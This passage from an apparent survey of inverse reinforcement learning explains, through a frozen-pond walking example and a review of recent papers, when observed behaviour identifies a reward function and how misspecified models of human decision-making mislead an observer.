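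A preference for simple rewards rules out some of the stranger candidates. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, the observer can hope for a good answer with high probability, even though the worst case is bad. This preference would count against a reward that assigns −900 to the fork and 1,010 to a lane. It would do little to rule out the wet-or-dry reward, which takes two numbers to write down, as the true reward does.

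The observer can learn more when the demonstrator faces a deadline. Cao and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose tastes stay the same as time runs out, and assume that the observer knows the final reward for each state. At the last step, only the immediate reward and this final reward affect the choice. The observer can therefore compare late choices with earlier ones to separate present rewards from future ones, and recover r(s, a) up to an added constant. This requires that the demonstrator can reach every state after the same number of steps, and that different sequences of actions vary enough in how long they keep the demonstrator in each state.

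The condition about reaching states excludes environments that move through a fixed cycle. If stage one always leads to stage two, an observer can add c to every reward at stage one and subtract c/γ at stage two without changing any choice. Even with a suitable deadline, r(s, a) is an average over next states, so if the true reward depends on the next state, it can be redistributed among next states without changing that average.

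### Choosing without further evidence

More observations can shrink the feasible set. Cao and colleagues prove, for example, that an observer can determine r(s, a) up to a constant from two demonstrators with the same reward but sufficiently different transition laws. An observer who cannot get more evidence has to choose one reward from the set or average over it.

Many algorithms use a mathematical convention to choose one reward from the feasible set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the reward that least squares selects and provides guarantees on how accurately an observer can estimate it from limited data. These guarantees help in comparing algorithms, but an accurate estimate of the least-squares reward may still be a poor estimate of the demonstrator's reward.

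*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing approaches into best-case, worst-case and average-case methods. The example with B and C shows how they differ. Suppose the action now always leads to B, the alternative is still worth 4, and b lies between 0 and 10.

A best-case method picks any feasible reward and treats it as the right one. If it picks (0, 10), it rejects the action. A worst-case method compares the largest possible loss from each choice. This is 4 for taking the action, if B is worth nothing, and 6 for refusing it, if B is worth 10, so the method takes the action. An average-case method that weights all values of b equally gets an average of 5, which is more than 4, so it also takes the action.

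Without the bound on b, both possible losses are infinite and the worst-case method has no basis for a choice. Lazzati and Metelli construct a small problem in which every policy's worst-case loss is infinite. They also object that worst-case methods can be too cautious and are generally hard to compute. Averaging is easier to compute because a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward. A planner can therefore minimise its average loss over the feasible set by planning with the average reward, which they call the centroid.

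Averaging requires a prior, which gives each possible reward a weight before the observer sees any behaviour. A common choice gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli argue that this prior is biased. In their example, a very patient person can stay on a bench forever or go through a one-way door into a garden, where there are two things to do. The person has four possible plans, since either staying or leaving can be paired with either garden activity. The equal-weight prior gives each plan to stay a probability of only a sixth, rather than the quarter one might expect, because staying is best only if the bench has a higher reward than both activities.

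This may not be a fault. A garden with two activities is more likely to contain something a stranger would prefer to sitting on a bench. Lazzati and Metelli themselves show that the imbalance among deterministic policies disappears on average if the transition law is also random. Once the observer knows the demonstrator's policy in every state, the weight given to other policies no longer affects the inference, which then depends on how the prior spreads its weight inside the feasible set.

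Their replacement prior limits the state values and the shortfalls of the actions, instead of limiting the rewards directly. It gives the relevant policies equal weight in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one. They do not suppose that people's rewards really follow it, and treat it as a mathematical tool. Its main attraction is that the centroid then has a simple formula for each behaviour model, up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant:

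| Behaviour model | Centroid of the feasible set |
|---|---|
| Optimal choice | 1 for the demonstrated action, 0 for any other |
| Boltzmann choice | log of the action's probability divided by that of the likeliest action |
| Maximum causal entropy | log of the action's probability |

The formulas are simple because the prior is symmetrical in v. Positive and negative state values cancel in the average, leaving only the evidence from the policy. An observer can therefore estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone and needs an environment model only for planning. For example, if an optimal expert follows a fixed policy through ten states and visits each on at least one trip in ten, 53 sufficiently long trips are enough to find the exact centroid with 95% probability.

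In the original environment, planning with the centroid is optimal for the demonstrator's true reward. At the pond, the centroid for maximum causal entropy is the bottom row of the earlier table: −0.61 for crossing, −0.79 for the path and −0.69 for a lane. A planner with this reward correctly crosses the ice in January, but it also crosses in March, when the path is best. The March failure lies outside the method's setting, because Lazzati and Metelli consider only rewards that depend on the state and the action. The centroid also fails within that setting when the planner is more patient. With γ at 0.99, crossing is worth −0.61 and the path −1.47, so the planner crosses where the true reward favours the path. Fu, Luo and Levine considered the log-probability reward in 2017 and found that it could lead to errors in new environments. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this, but defend the reward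 because it minimises the average loss when the observer has no other information.

The experiments tested the method on 10-by-10 grids with five actions: four arrows and a command to stay put. In the new environment the arrows were reversed, so pressing left moved the agent right, and some versions also had a new starting cell, a new discount factor or forbidden cells. Copying the expert's policy produced fairly meaningless behaviour on the reversed grid. Planning with an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set produced behaviour with little relation to the expert's.

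The centroid did better at resembling the expert. Its planner behaved much like a policy built to match, as closely as possible, how often the expert took each action in each cell. The main difference was that the centroid treats all the cells the expert visited as equally important. When forbidden cells blocked the way and γ was 0.9, the matching policy went around them to reach the expert's usual cells, while the centroid planner went to nearer ones. The centroid planner made the detour only when γ was raised to 0.99.

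These simulations began with a policy and compared only behaviour, so they do not measure how well the planner served the expert's aims. On a reversed grid, matching the expert's behaviour can conflict with serving those aims. The centroid rewards pressing the same arrow in the same cell, but an expert who pressed right to reach a cell on the right would now need to press left.

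## Choosing observations that narrow the ambiguity

An observer who can watch more people, or the same people elsewhere, may not have to pick a reward from the feasible set by convention. Suppose some of the January walkers have the same tastes as the rest but are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, 31% of the patient walkers cross the ice, compared with 54% of the others. These two figures are enough for the observer to tell that the reward lies in the lanes and not at the fork.

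Write c for the reward for crossing, p for the reward for taking the path, and f for the soft value of the fork, which is the same for everyone because the trip ends one step later. The logarithm of the odds of crossing is the difference between the soft Q values of the two actions:

c − p − 0.9 f = 0.176 for the ordinary walkers

c − p − 0.99 f = −0.786 for the patient walkers

Subtracting gives 0.09 f = 0.962, so f is 10.69. Walkers use both lanes equally, so each lane has a reward of 10.69 − ln 2 = 10. If the reward had been at the fork, f would have been 0.69 and 53% of the patient walkers would have crossed. The only remaining ambiguity is that the same number could be added to both c and p. This can't change anyone's choices unless walkers start coming back to the cottage.

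Watching the ordinary walkers in March as well would rule out the wet-or-dry reward, but it would not settle this. The path always leads to the fork in both months, so p and f appear only in the sum p + 0.9f, and the observer can't separate them.

### Counting the equations

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a general test. They assume two demonstrators who share a reward r(s, a) and maximise causal entropy, each in their own environment. Cao and colleagues' formula expresses the reward through one demonstrator's policy and unknown state values. Both demonstrators have the same reward, so the two expressions must agree for every state and action. With the unknown state values on the left and the observed policies on the right, this gives:

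[ v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) ] − [ v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) ] = λ log [ π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s) ]

Each combination of state and action gives one such linear equation, and there are 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. A grid of 100 cells with five moves gives 500 equations in 200 unknowns. These may still not determine all the unknowns, because some equations may follow from others. The rank of the system is the number of independent equations.

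The highest possible rank is 2|S| − 1 rather than 2|S|, because adding a constant k to every reward leaves all choices unchanged. In the equations, this raises v₁ by k/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by k/(1 − γ₂), and the two changes cancel. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1. If the two environments are identical, the left side is zero whenever v₁ = v₂, so the rank is at most |S| and the second demonstrator adds no information.

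Cao and colleagues had found an equivalent condition, but it is hard to check because it refers to all possible pairs of value functions. A computer can find the rank directly. The left side of the equations contains only the transition laws and discount factors, so an observer can run the test before collecting any demonstrations and look for a better pair of environments if the first pair fails. With K demonstrators, the required rank is K|S| − 1.

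When the demonstrators share an environment and differ only in patience, the test requires the available actions to differ enough in where they lead. If the states are assigned any numbers that are not all equal, at least one state must offer two actions that lead to different numbers on average.

The observer also has to know the discount factors. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), the economist John Rust showed in 1994 that choices in models of this kind do not reveal the discount factor without further restrictions. An observer who wrongly thought the patient walkers had a discount factor of 0.95 would divide 0.962 by 0.05 instead of 0.09, and conclude that each lane was worth 18.6.

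The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action, which is not true at the pond. An observer can satisfy this assumption by attaching the rewards to being in the shop or in the water.

### A weaker test for one new environment

Often an observer only needs to predict the best behaviour in one new environment. Rolland and colleagues test whether the demonstrations are enough for this by adding an imaginary third demonstrator who acts there. This demonstrator brings |S| new unknowns, so the rank rises by at least |S|. If it rises by exactly |S|, the extra equations determine the new unknowns but don't narrow down the reward, and every reward that fits the first two demonstrators gives the right policy in the new environment. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits the first two demonstrators gives a worse policy there.

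The test does not require a real third demonstrator, only the new transition law and discount factor. It would fail for a patient planner at the pond if the observer had seen only the ordinary walkers, in January and March.

Rolland and colleagues also find that two demonstrators with different discount factors are enough to predict behaviour under any third discount factor in the same environment if at least one action commutes with all the others. Two actions commute if taking them in either order gives the same chances of ending up in each state. An action that leaves the state unchanged always commutes, so any environment with such an action meets the condition. Without a commuting action, transfer can fail, as it does in their example with three states and two actions. Moves on a grid do not quite commute because of the edges, but two demonstrators were still enough in their grid experiment.

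### Variables nobody can influence

Rolland and colleagues tested their conditions on simulated demonstrators whose exact policies they knew. In 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35 (2 × 18 − 1). In a 100-cell grid, one demonstrator slipped to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time and the other 20%. The test succeeded, and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant, including separate penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. The test also succeeded when the demonstrators slipped equally often and differed only in their discount factors.

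Adding wind made the reward impossible to identify with any number of demonstrators, because none of them could influence the wind. The wind pushed the agent one extra step in one of four directions, and each state now recorded the wind direction as well as the agent's position, which made 400 states.

Suppose an observer adds 5 to every reward in states where the wind blows north. Demonstrators now get more reward in those states, but they can't make the wind blow north more often, so their best choices stay the same. This remains true in any environment where people's actions don't affect the wind, even if it blows north more often there. Economists call such a variable exogenous. Weather, customer demand and stock prices are common examples.

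The gap is harmless as long as none of the available options affect the variable. For example, a walker's choices between the ice and the path won't reveal whether they love sunshine. An adviser who only plans walks doesn't need to know, but one who can also book the walker a holiday in Spain does.

The weaker test confirmed this in the windy grid. Four demonstrators, each facing a different mix of winds, were enough to predict the best policy under any other mix, and further demonstrators added nothing. Rolland and colleagues suspect this number reflects the four wind directions.

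They found a larger gap in a standard model of corporate investment, in which a firm decides how much to invest given its capital while its productivity drifts at random. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, the model has 400 states, so identification needs a rank of 799. Two firms with productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 gave a rank of only 552, which leaves 248 free numbers. Twenty of these are separate constants for the 20 productivity levels, and most of the rest presumably remain because the firms differ only in how volatile their productivity is. Even so, the two firms' choices were enough to predict the best policy for a third firm with a volatility of 0.6.

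Restricting the reward to known features removed the ambiguity. The true reward in this model is sales plus the capital left after depreciation, minus investment. An observer who knows that only these three features matter needs to find only their three weights. The enlarged system, with 800 state values and three weights as unknowns, had a rank of 803, so the observer could recover the weights exactly. No combination of the three features gives the same reward in every state or an arbitrary bonus for high productivity, so the observer could no longer add either one to the reward. However, the observer has to be right about the features. If the managers also enjoyed running a large firm, the method could capture that only through the same three weights, if at all.

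### Passing the test with too little data

All of these results assume that the observer knows the demonstrators' policies exactly, but real observers have only samples. If an observer of the pond sees 1,000 ordinary walkers and 1,000 patient ones, the estimate of the fork's value has a standard error of about 1. If the patient walkers had a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.99, the observer would divide by 0.01 instead of 0.09, and the standard error would be about 9. Both designs pass the rank test, but the second needs about 75 times as many walkers to reach the same precision.

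Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which an observer could infer the exact negative of the true reward. There are two states, and the demonstrators earn 1 per step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one of the two actions in state 0, called "stay", raises it by a small amount β. For any β above zero, the rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1, so the two environments pass the test.

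The negated reward, which is −1 in state 1, fits the first demonstrator perfectly, because actions make no difference there and any reward predicts random choice. It also nearly fits the second. With β at 0.01, that demonstrator chooses "stay" 49.8% of the time, and the negated reward predicts 50.2%. An observer would have to see about 50,000 choices in state 0 before this gap reached two standard errors.

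In a third environment, "stay" always works, the other action in state 0 always leads to state 1, and nobody can leave state 1. A planner with the negated reward now stays in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step, avoiding the only state the demonstrators liked. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the loss at about 4.81, out of a best possible total of about 16.2, counting the entropy bonus and averaging over the two starting states. (Their printed definition of the third environment puts the "stay" action in state 1, which would give a loss of about 1.1. The version described here reproduces their figure.)

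Principal angles can measure the difference between two environments. The changes to the reward that leave one demonstrator's choices unchanged form a flat surface, like a line or a plane but usually with more dimensions. With two demonstrators, the true reward lies where two such surfaces meet. With limited data, the observer knows only that the reward is close to both.

The same problem arises with two straight roads. Someone within ten metres of both is at most about 14 metres from the crossroads if the roads cross at right angles, but could be more than a kilometre away if they cross at an angle of one degree. The first principal angle between two environments is always zero, because both surfaces contain the direction that adds a constant to the reward. The second is the smallest angle left after removing this shared direction, and it is above zero exactly when the environments pass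 the rank test. In the two-state example, this second angle shrinks in proportion to β.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this angle, θ₂, in a guarantee for two demonstrators. Suppose both demonstrators come within ε̂ of the best possible total under the inferred reward. A planner who uses this reward under any other transition law then loses at most

ε̂ / [ η σ sin²(θ₂ / 2) ]

by the standard of the true reward. The constants η and σ depend on the size of the problem and on how random the demonstrators are. Reducing the angle from 90 degrees to 10 makes the bound about 66 times as large.

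The constants in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds are enormous. One example has two states, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, an entropy weight of 1, and at least 5% of the discounted time spent in each state. Their formula then multiplies ε̂ by about 2.5 × 10¹⁸, even for environments at right angles. Using a different measure of randomness, Tsallis entropy, reduces the factor to about 3.5 × 10¹². The number of demonstrations their algorithm needs grows as 1/ε̂², so nobody could collect enough to make either guarantee useful. The bounds cover the worst case, and the paper leaves open how far they can be tightened. Both bounds grow as the demonstrators become less random, because people who nearly always take the best action reveal little about how much worse the others are.

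The angle was a good guide in their experiments, even though the bound is so loose. They used a 6-by-6 grid with one demonstrator in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The wind strength, the chance of a push at each step, ranged from 1% to 100%, and stronger winds gave a larger second principal angle. The algorithm received between 1,000 and a million 100-step trajectories from each demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then planned with the inferred reward in a south wind and on a windless grid where each arrow action moved the agent in a different direction from before.

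Stronger winds during the demonstrations improved transfer in both tests, particularly on the grid with changed arrows. With a small angle, the inferred reward depended heavily on the algorithm's random starting point. The method also needed a lot of data, even on a grid with 36 cells and four actions.

An observer usually has to estimate the transition laws too, and a small error can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin based on the system's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the equations are to leaving more than the constant undetermined. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this value must exceed about 2.5 times the error in the estimated transition matrices.

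*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) extends the analysis to firms that compete with each other. A firm's choices depend on what it expects its rivals to do, so an observer also needs to see the firm face rivals who behave in different ways. A payoff that depends on a rival's action can look the same as one that doesn't if both have the same average over the rival's actions. With two states, two actions and one rival with two actions, the observer needs two transition laws and three rival policies.

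Under those three policies, the rival could enter a market with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. The policies would pass the rank test but provide almost no information. Liu and Lin write, "Identified is not the same as measured." If the rival's policies are ten times closer together, the observer needs about 100 times as much data. For a payoff that depends on two rivals jointly, the observer needs about 10,000 times as much.

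Data on US airlines show how little natural variation there can be. Across 241 routes on which both American and Southwest appear, Southwest was active in 95.4% of the route-quarters (one route for three months). The observed choices identified some of the ways in which American's payoff could depend on Southwest. But even the most favourable of these had an uncertainty interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while the observed behaviour spanned only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

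### One demonstrator and a nearby environment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a guarantee for a single demonstrator, which at first seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's result that the slightest change in the transition law can do unlimited damage. The planner's loss is at most

(2 / η) × the larger of 2ε̂ / σ and D² sin²(θ_max)

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. It is small when the two transition laws are close. D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the observer is willing to consider.

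A limit on the size of the rewards again reconciles the two. It keeps D finite, and if D were infinite, the guarantee would not bound the loss. Under this limit, halving a small angle cuts the second term to a quarter, but the guarantee still allows some loss. In earlier work, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward inferred from one demonstrator cannot transfer perfectly to every nearby transition law unless the observer restricts the reward's form as well as its size.

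The two guarantees therefore lead to opposite choices of environment. An observer with one demonstrator should look for an environment as similar as possible to the one where the reward will be used. If there are two demonstrators, the observer should place them in environments that differ as much as possible, which gives some protection in any environment where the planner is used.

### Letting the observer choose the environment

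Observers can sometimes arrange such differences themselves. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider a learner who chooses the environments in which to watch a demonstrator, but asks no questions. Earlier active learning methods stayed in one environment and asked the demonstrator what to do in particular states, or asked about the reward itself. Rolland and colleagues summarise the main result as recovering the reward up to a constant.

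This helps even with demonstrators who always choose optimally and so reveal only which action is best. Suppose the learner knows that the shop is worth 10 and the path 9, but not how much a walker minds falling into the water. If the learner could set the chance that the ice holds, it could start at 50%, see which way the walker goes, and halve the remaining range with each trial. The walker switches at 95%, where crossing and taking the path are both worth 9. Ten trials narrow the switching point to a range of about a thousandth, which gives the reward for falling in to within 0.4 of the correct value, −10. Watching a thousand walkers on the January ice would show only that the reward is above −90, since they would all cross.

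In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) collect behaviour across several tasks to generalise to new ones. They point out that earlier work with several environments mostly aimed to reproduce good behaviour in those same environments. Their approach, like the pond experiment, relies on the demonstrator understanding each new task. Walkers who had not heard about the thaw would mislead the learner, like the visitors who arrived in March.

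### Predicting a response without finding the reward

Economists face the same problem when they use past choices to predict how people will respond to a new policy. They make these predictions, called counterfactuals, with dynamic discrete choice models. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that an observer can predict some responses exactly without knowing which reward in the feasible set is correct.

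The pond example shows which observations narrow the ambiguity. The table gives the share of January walkers predicted to cross after various changes, under each of three rewards that all fit the original behaviour. The last column uses the reward that makes every state's value zero, so each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability.

| Change | True reward | Credit at the fork | No state has value |
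|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Add 1 to the reward for taking the path | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Close one lane | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Raise the lane rewards by a tenth | 33% | 54% | 56% |
| Raise γ to 0.99 | 31% | 53% | 54% |

All three rewards predict the same response when someone adds a fixed amount to a reward or removes an action. These are the two main cases in which Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that choices determine the response, although this can fail if removing an action also removes states. The predictions can differ for a proportional change, because its size depends on the original reward. Raising the lane rewards by a tenth should draw walkers off the ice, but the reward in the last column predicts that more of them will cross. Earlier economists had shown that past choices generally do not determine how people respond to a changed transition law.

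The choices also determine the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the log-probability reward gives this difference correctly. In January, for example, this reward correctly gives always crossing a value 0.8 higher than always taking the path and the left lane. Changing the discount factor invalidates the comparison, as it did for the centroid.

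Economists often deal with the ambiguity by setting some unknown payoff to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate firms that decide when to enter and leave a market. If an economist wrongly assumes that the firms have no fixed costs, the estimated profits are too high. The model can then explain why more firms don't enter only if entry costs are high, and why some leave only if the scrap value is high. It fits the original behaviour perfectly, but when the government pays a percentage of entry costs, the model predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect the subsidy.

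The three economists found a similar problem in American farming. One of them, Paul Scott, had earlier modelled how landowners decide whether to plant crops, and had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. The three tested that assumption using farmland resale prices as a separate measure of what the land was worth to its owners, and rejected it. For an observer in IRL, having these prices would be like learning v(s) from an outside source.

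The two versions of the model predicted the same land-use response to a lasting change in crop returns. But their predictions differed for a rise in replanting costs, which a fertiliser tax might cause, even on whether farmers would plant more or less.

Predicting what people will do is also easier than predicting how well off they will be. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that whenever observed choices are enough to work out a policy's effect on welfare, they are also enough to work out its effect on behaviour, but the reverse does not always hold. An observer may therefore know exactly how people would respond to a policy and still not know whether it would be good for them.

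## Choosing a model of how people decide

The last two sections took the behaviour model as given. In practice the observer has to choose one, and the wrong choice can lead the observer to mistake a limit on someone's thinking for one of that person's values.

Suppose the March walkers know how likely the ice is to hold but look only one step ahead. They compare the average reward for crossing, 6, with the reward for setting out on the path, 0, and ignore that the path leads to the shop. With Boltzmann noise (β = 1), only about one in 400 takes the path. An observer who assumes they look all the way ahead knows the path is worth 9, and so concludes that crossing must be worth 15. Solving 8 + 0.2x = 15 gives x = 35, which would make falling into the water three and a half times as good as reaching the shop.

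This reward predicts the March choices perfectly and will keep doing so as long as the walkers stay short-sighted. But if someone put up a signpost at the cottage showing that the path leads to the shop, most of the walkers would go round. A planner using the inferred reward would still send them over the ice, by the thinnest ice it could find.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites Steinhardt and Evans's warning that a wrong model of people's errors can lead to arbitrarily bad results. Testing the model's predictions is not enough to prevent this, because an observer can compare predicted actions with recorded ones but has no record of the reward. A good fit to the actions therefore does not show that the inferred reward is right.

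Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that has the right goal but makes a few errors about how the work leads to it might predict only 97. An observer who chooses by accuracy will pick the first model, which will wrongly predict that the person keeps doing the boring task when a shortcut to the goal appears.

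Correcting for the wrong bias can also backfire. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student expects it to take two weeks, starts a month early, and still misses the deadline. An observer who instead attributed the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

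The opposite error is to treat a value as a mistake. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the features in a reward model inevitably miss some of what the expert cared about. If some walkers go around the pond to see the ducks, but the observer's model doesn't include ducks as a feature, their choices will look like noise.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

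An observer can't avoid these errors by inferring the decision procedure along with the reward from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't determine both. They model a person as a reward and a procedure that turns any reward into a policy. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so watching for longer would add nothing.

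For any reward at all, some procedure turns it into the observed policy. The proof takes one line, because the procedure can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. For a walker who crosses the ice in January and goes round in March, every pair below fits perfectly:

| Decision procedure | Reward | What a planner maximising this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest long-run value | 10 for the shop, −10 for the water | Crosses in January, goes round in March |
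| Choose the lowest long-run value | −10 for the shop, 10 for the water | Goes round in January, crosses in March |
| Choose the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | Copies the walker |
| Choose the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | Avoids doing what the walker does |
| Follow fixed habits, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no reason to prefer any action |

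The second row describes a perfect minimiser of the opposite reward. Such a person behaves exactly like a perfect maximiser in every environment, so watching walkers on other ponds would not help tell the two apart. But an assistant that used the reward in the second row would do the wrong thing in both months. A cautious policy would not remove the risk either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which shows that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

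When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the procedure to the reward in any pair that fits gives the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are nearly as simple as a pair that fits can be. The second pair is the first with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple.

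Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the pair most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how large each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include details like these, which a pair that attributes everything to habit can omit.

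One reply is that the same argument would count against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but someone could propose a "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics. The second part of the reply is that the informal argument has a gap. Human behaviour is very complex, and the shortest program that generates it might work through goals and biases. If so, the reasonable pair would be as simple as any, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they add something to the policy.

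*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, addresses the comparison with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, the choice between them makes no practical difference. But two rewards that predict the same choices can require opposite actions from someone trying to help.

The informal argument does have a gap, but the two minus signs remain a problem. Suppose they make the program three bits longer. A standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit, so the reversed reward would be one-eighth as probable as the true one, and no observation could change that ratio. If these were the only two candidates, the average reward would be 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9 of the true one, and a planner could safely use it. But the three-bit difference depends on the programming language. In a language where "minimise" is shorter to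 write than "maximise", the reversed reward could be more probable than the true one.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that do not come from observation. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

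Knowing how someone reached a decision may also help us infer what they value. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The rewards in these two explanations are exact opposites. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether her calculation used the cards or Bob's behaviour, but would first have to work out what each part of the calculation in her brain represents.

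Shah and colleagues list some assumptions that could get round the result. They assume that a person uses the same simple procedure in similar environments, although they admit that people may have different biases for different tasks. A minimiser can also be consistent, so this assumption doesn't rule one out. The observer therefore also needs either to assume that the person is close to optimal or to know the true reward for some tasks. For example, an observer who sees a walker set out with a shopping list could assume that the walker wants to reach the shop on that trip, and treat that as the known reward.

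### How much error the standard models tolerate

The three standard behaviour models avoid the impossibility result by assuming that people choose optimally or nearly optimally. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from each model before the observer may infer a wrong reward, even with unlimited data. Their weaker standard for a correct inference is that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a planner can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

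| Model the observer assumes | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the full ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | Any rule that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the likeliest (Theorem 56) | A wrong β (Theorem 57) |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong α (Theorem 59) |
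| Optimal choice | None (Theorem 58) | None (Theorem 58) |

Theorem 56 covers a wide range of behaviour, because it still holds when an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice is wrong about how often people make each mistake. But it does not cover demonstrators who maximise causal entropy, since they sometimes prefer an action that leaves more options open. If the January path had three equally good lanes instead of two, only 45% of these walkers would cross the ice, even though crossing earns more reward. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice would wrongly conclude that the path was better.

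A single walker on the January path can mislead an observer who assumes people choose optimally. Skalse and Abate first published these results in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where they conclude that the Boltzmann model is substantially more robust than the optimality model, with maximum causal entropy somewhere in between.

A wrong β is harmless in these theorems because it only multiplies the reward by a positive number. If the walkers' true β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, doubling every reward fits their behaviour and leads to the same plans everywhere. But if the observer has fixed the shop at 10, as in the earlier calculations, the error changes the plans. With β at 2, 83% of January walkers cross, so the observer solves 0.9 + 0.01x = 1.6 and gets x = 70. This reward still ranks crossing above the path in January, as the theorem guarantees, but planning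 with it in March sends the walkers onto the melting ice.

None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor, even when only the best policies matter. Skalse and Abate find this surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. For example, if the January walkers have a discount factor of 0.99 and choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, 48% of them cross. An observer who assumes 0.9 would mistake their patience for fear of the water and infer that falling in is worth −100. Assuming the wrong transition law causes the same kind of failure, which matters when people have false beliefs about the world.

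Small errors in predicting behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. A walker who crosses the ice 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to one who crosses it 49.9% of the time, but the first slightly prefers the ice and the second slightly prefers the path. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behaviour model can rule out this kind of reversal (Theorem 72). Their proof relies on demonstrators who are nearly indifferent to everything, so they suggest requiring rewards to have some minimum size.

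### Building known biases into the model

Researchers have also tried to make the behaviour model more realistic. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but a month later some of them would take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. Someone with a fixed discount factor would never reverse their choice like this. Hyperbolic discounting can explain the reversal because it reduces the value of a reward steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that.

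Shah and colleagues illustrate this on a simulated grid. A "naive" hyperbolic discounter sets out for a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way. A "sophisticated" one expects to be tempted and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the smaller reward. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice might conclude that the naive agent wanted only the smaller reward and that the sophisticated agent disliked it.

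Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested IRL with many such models from psychology. They found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. This result is more encouraging than Theorem 72, which concerns the worst case.

A bias can even help an observer infer what someone prefers, if the observer models it correctly. In one of their examples, a person chooses between two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and goes for the larger one, which reveals their preference.

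### Learning the decision procedure

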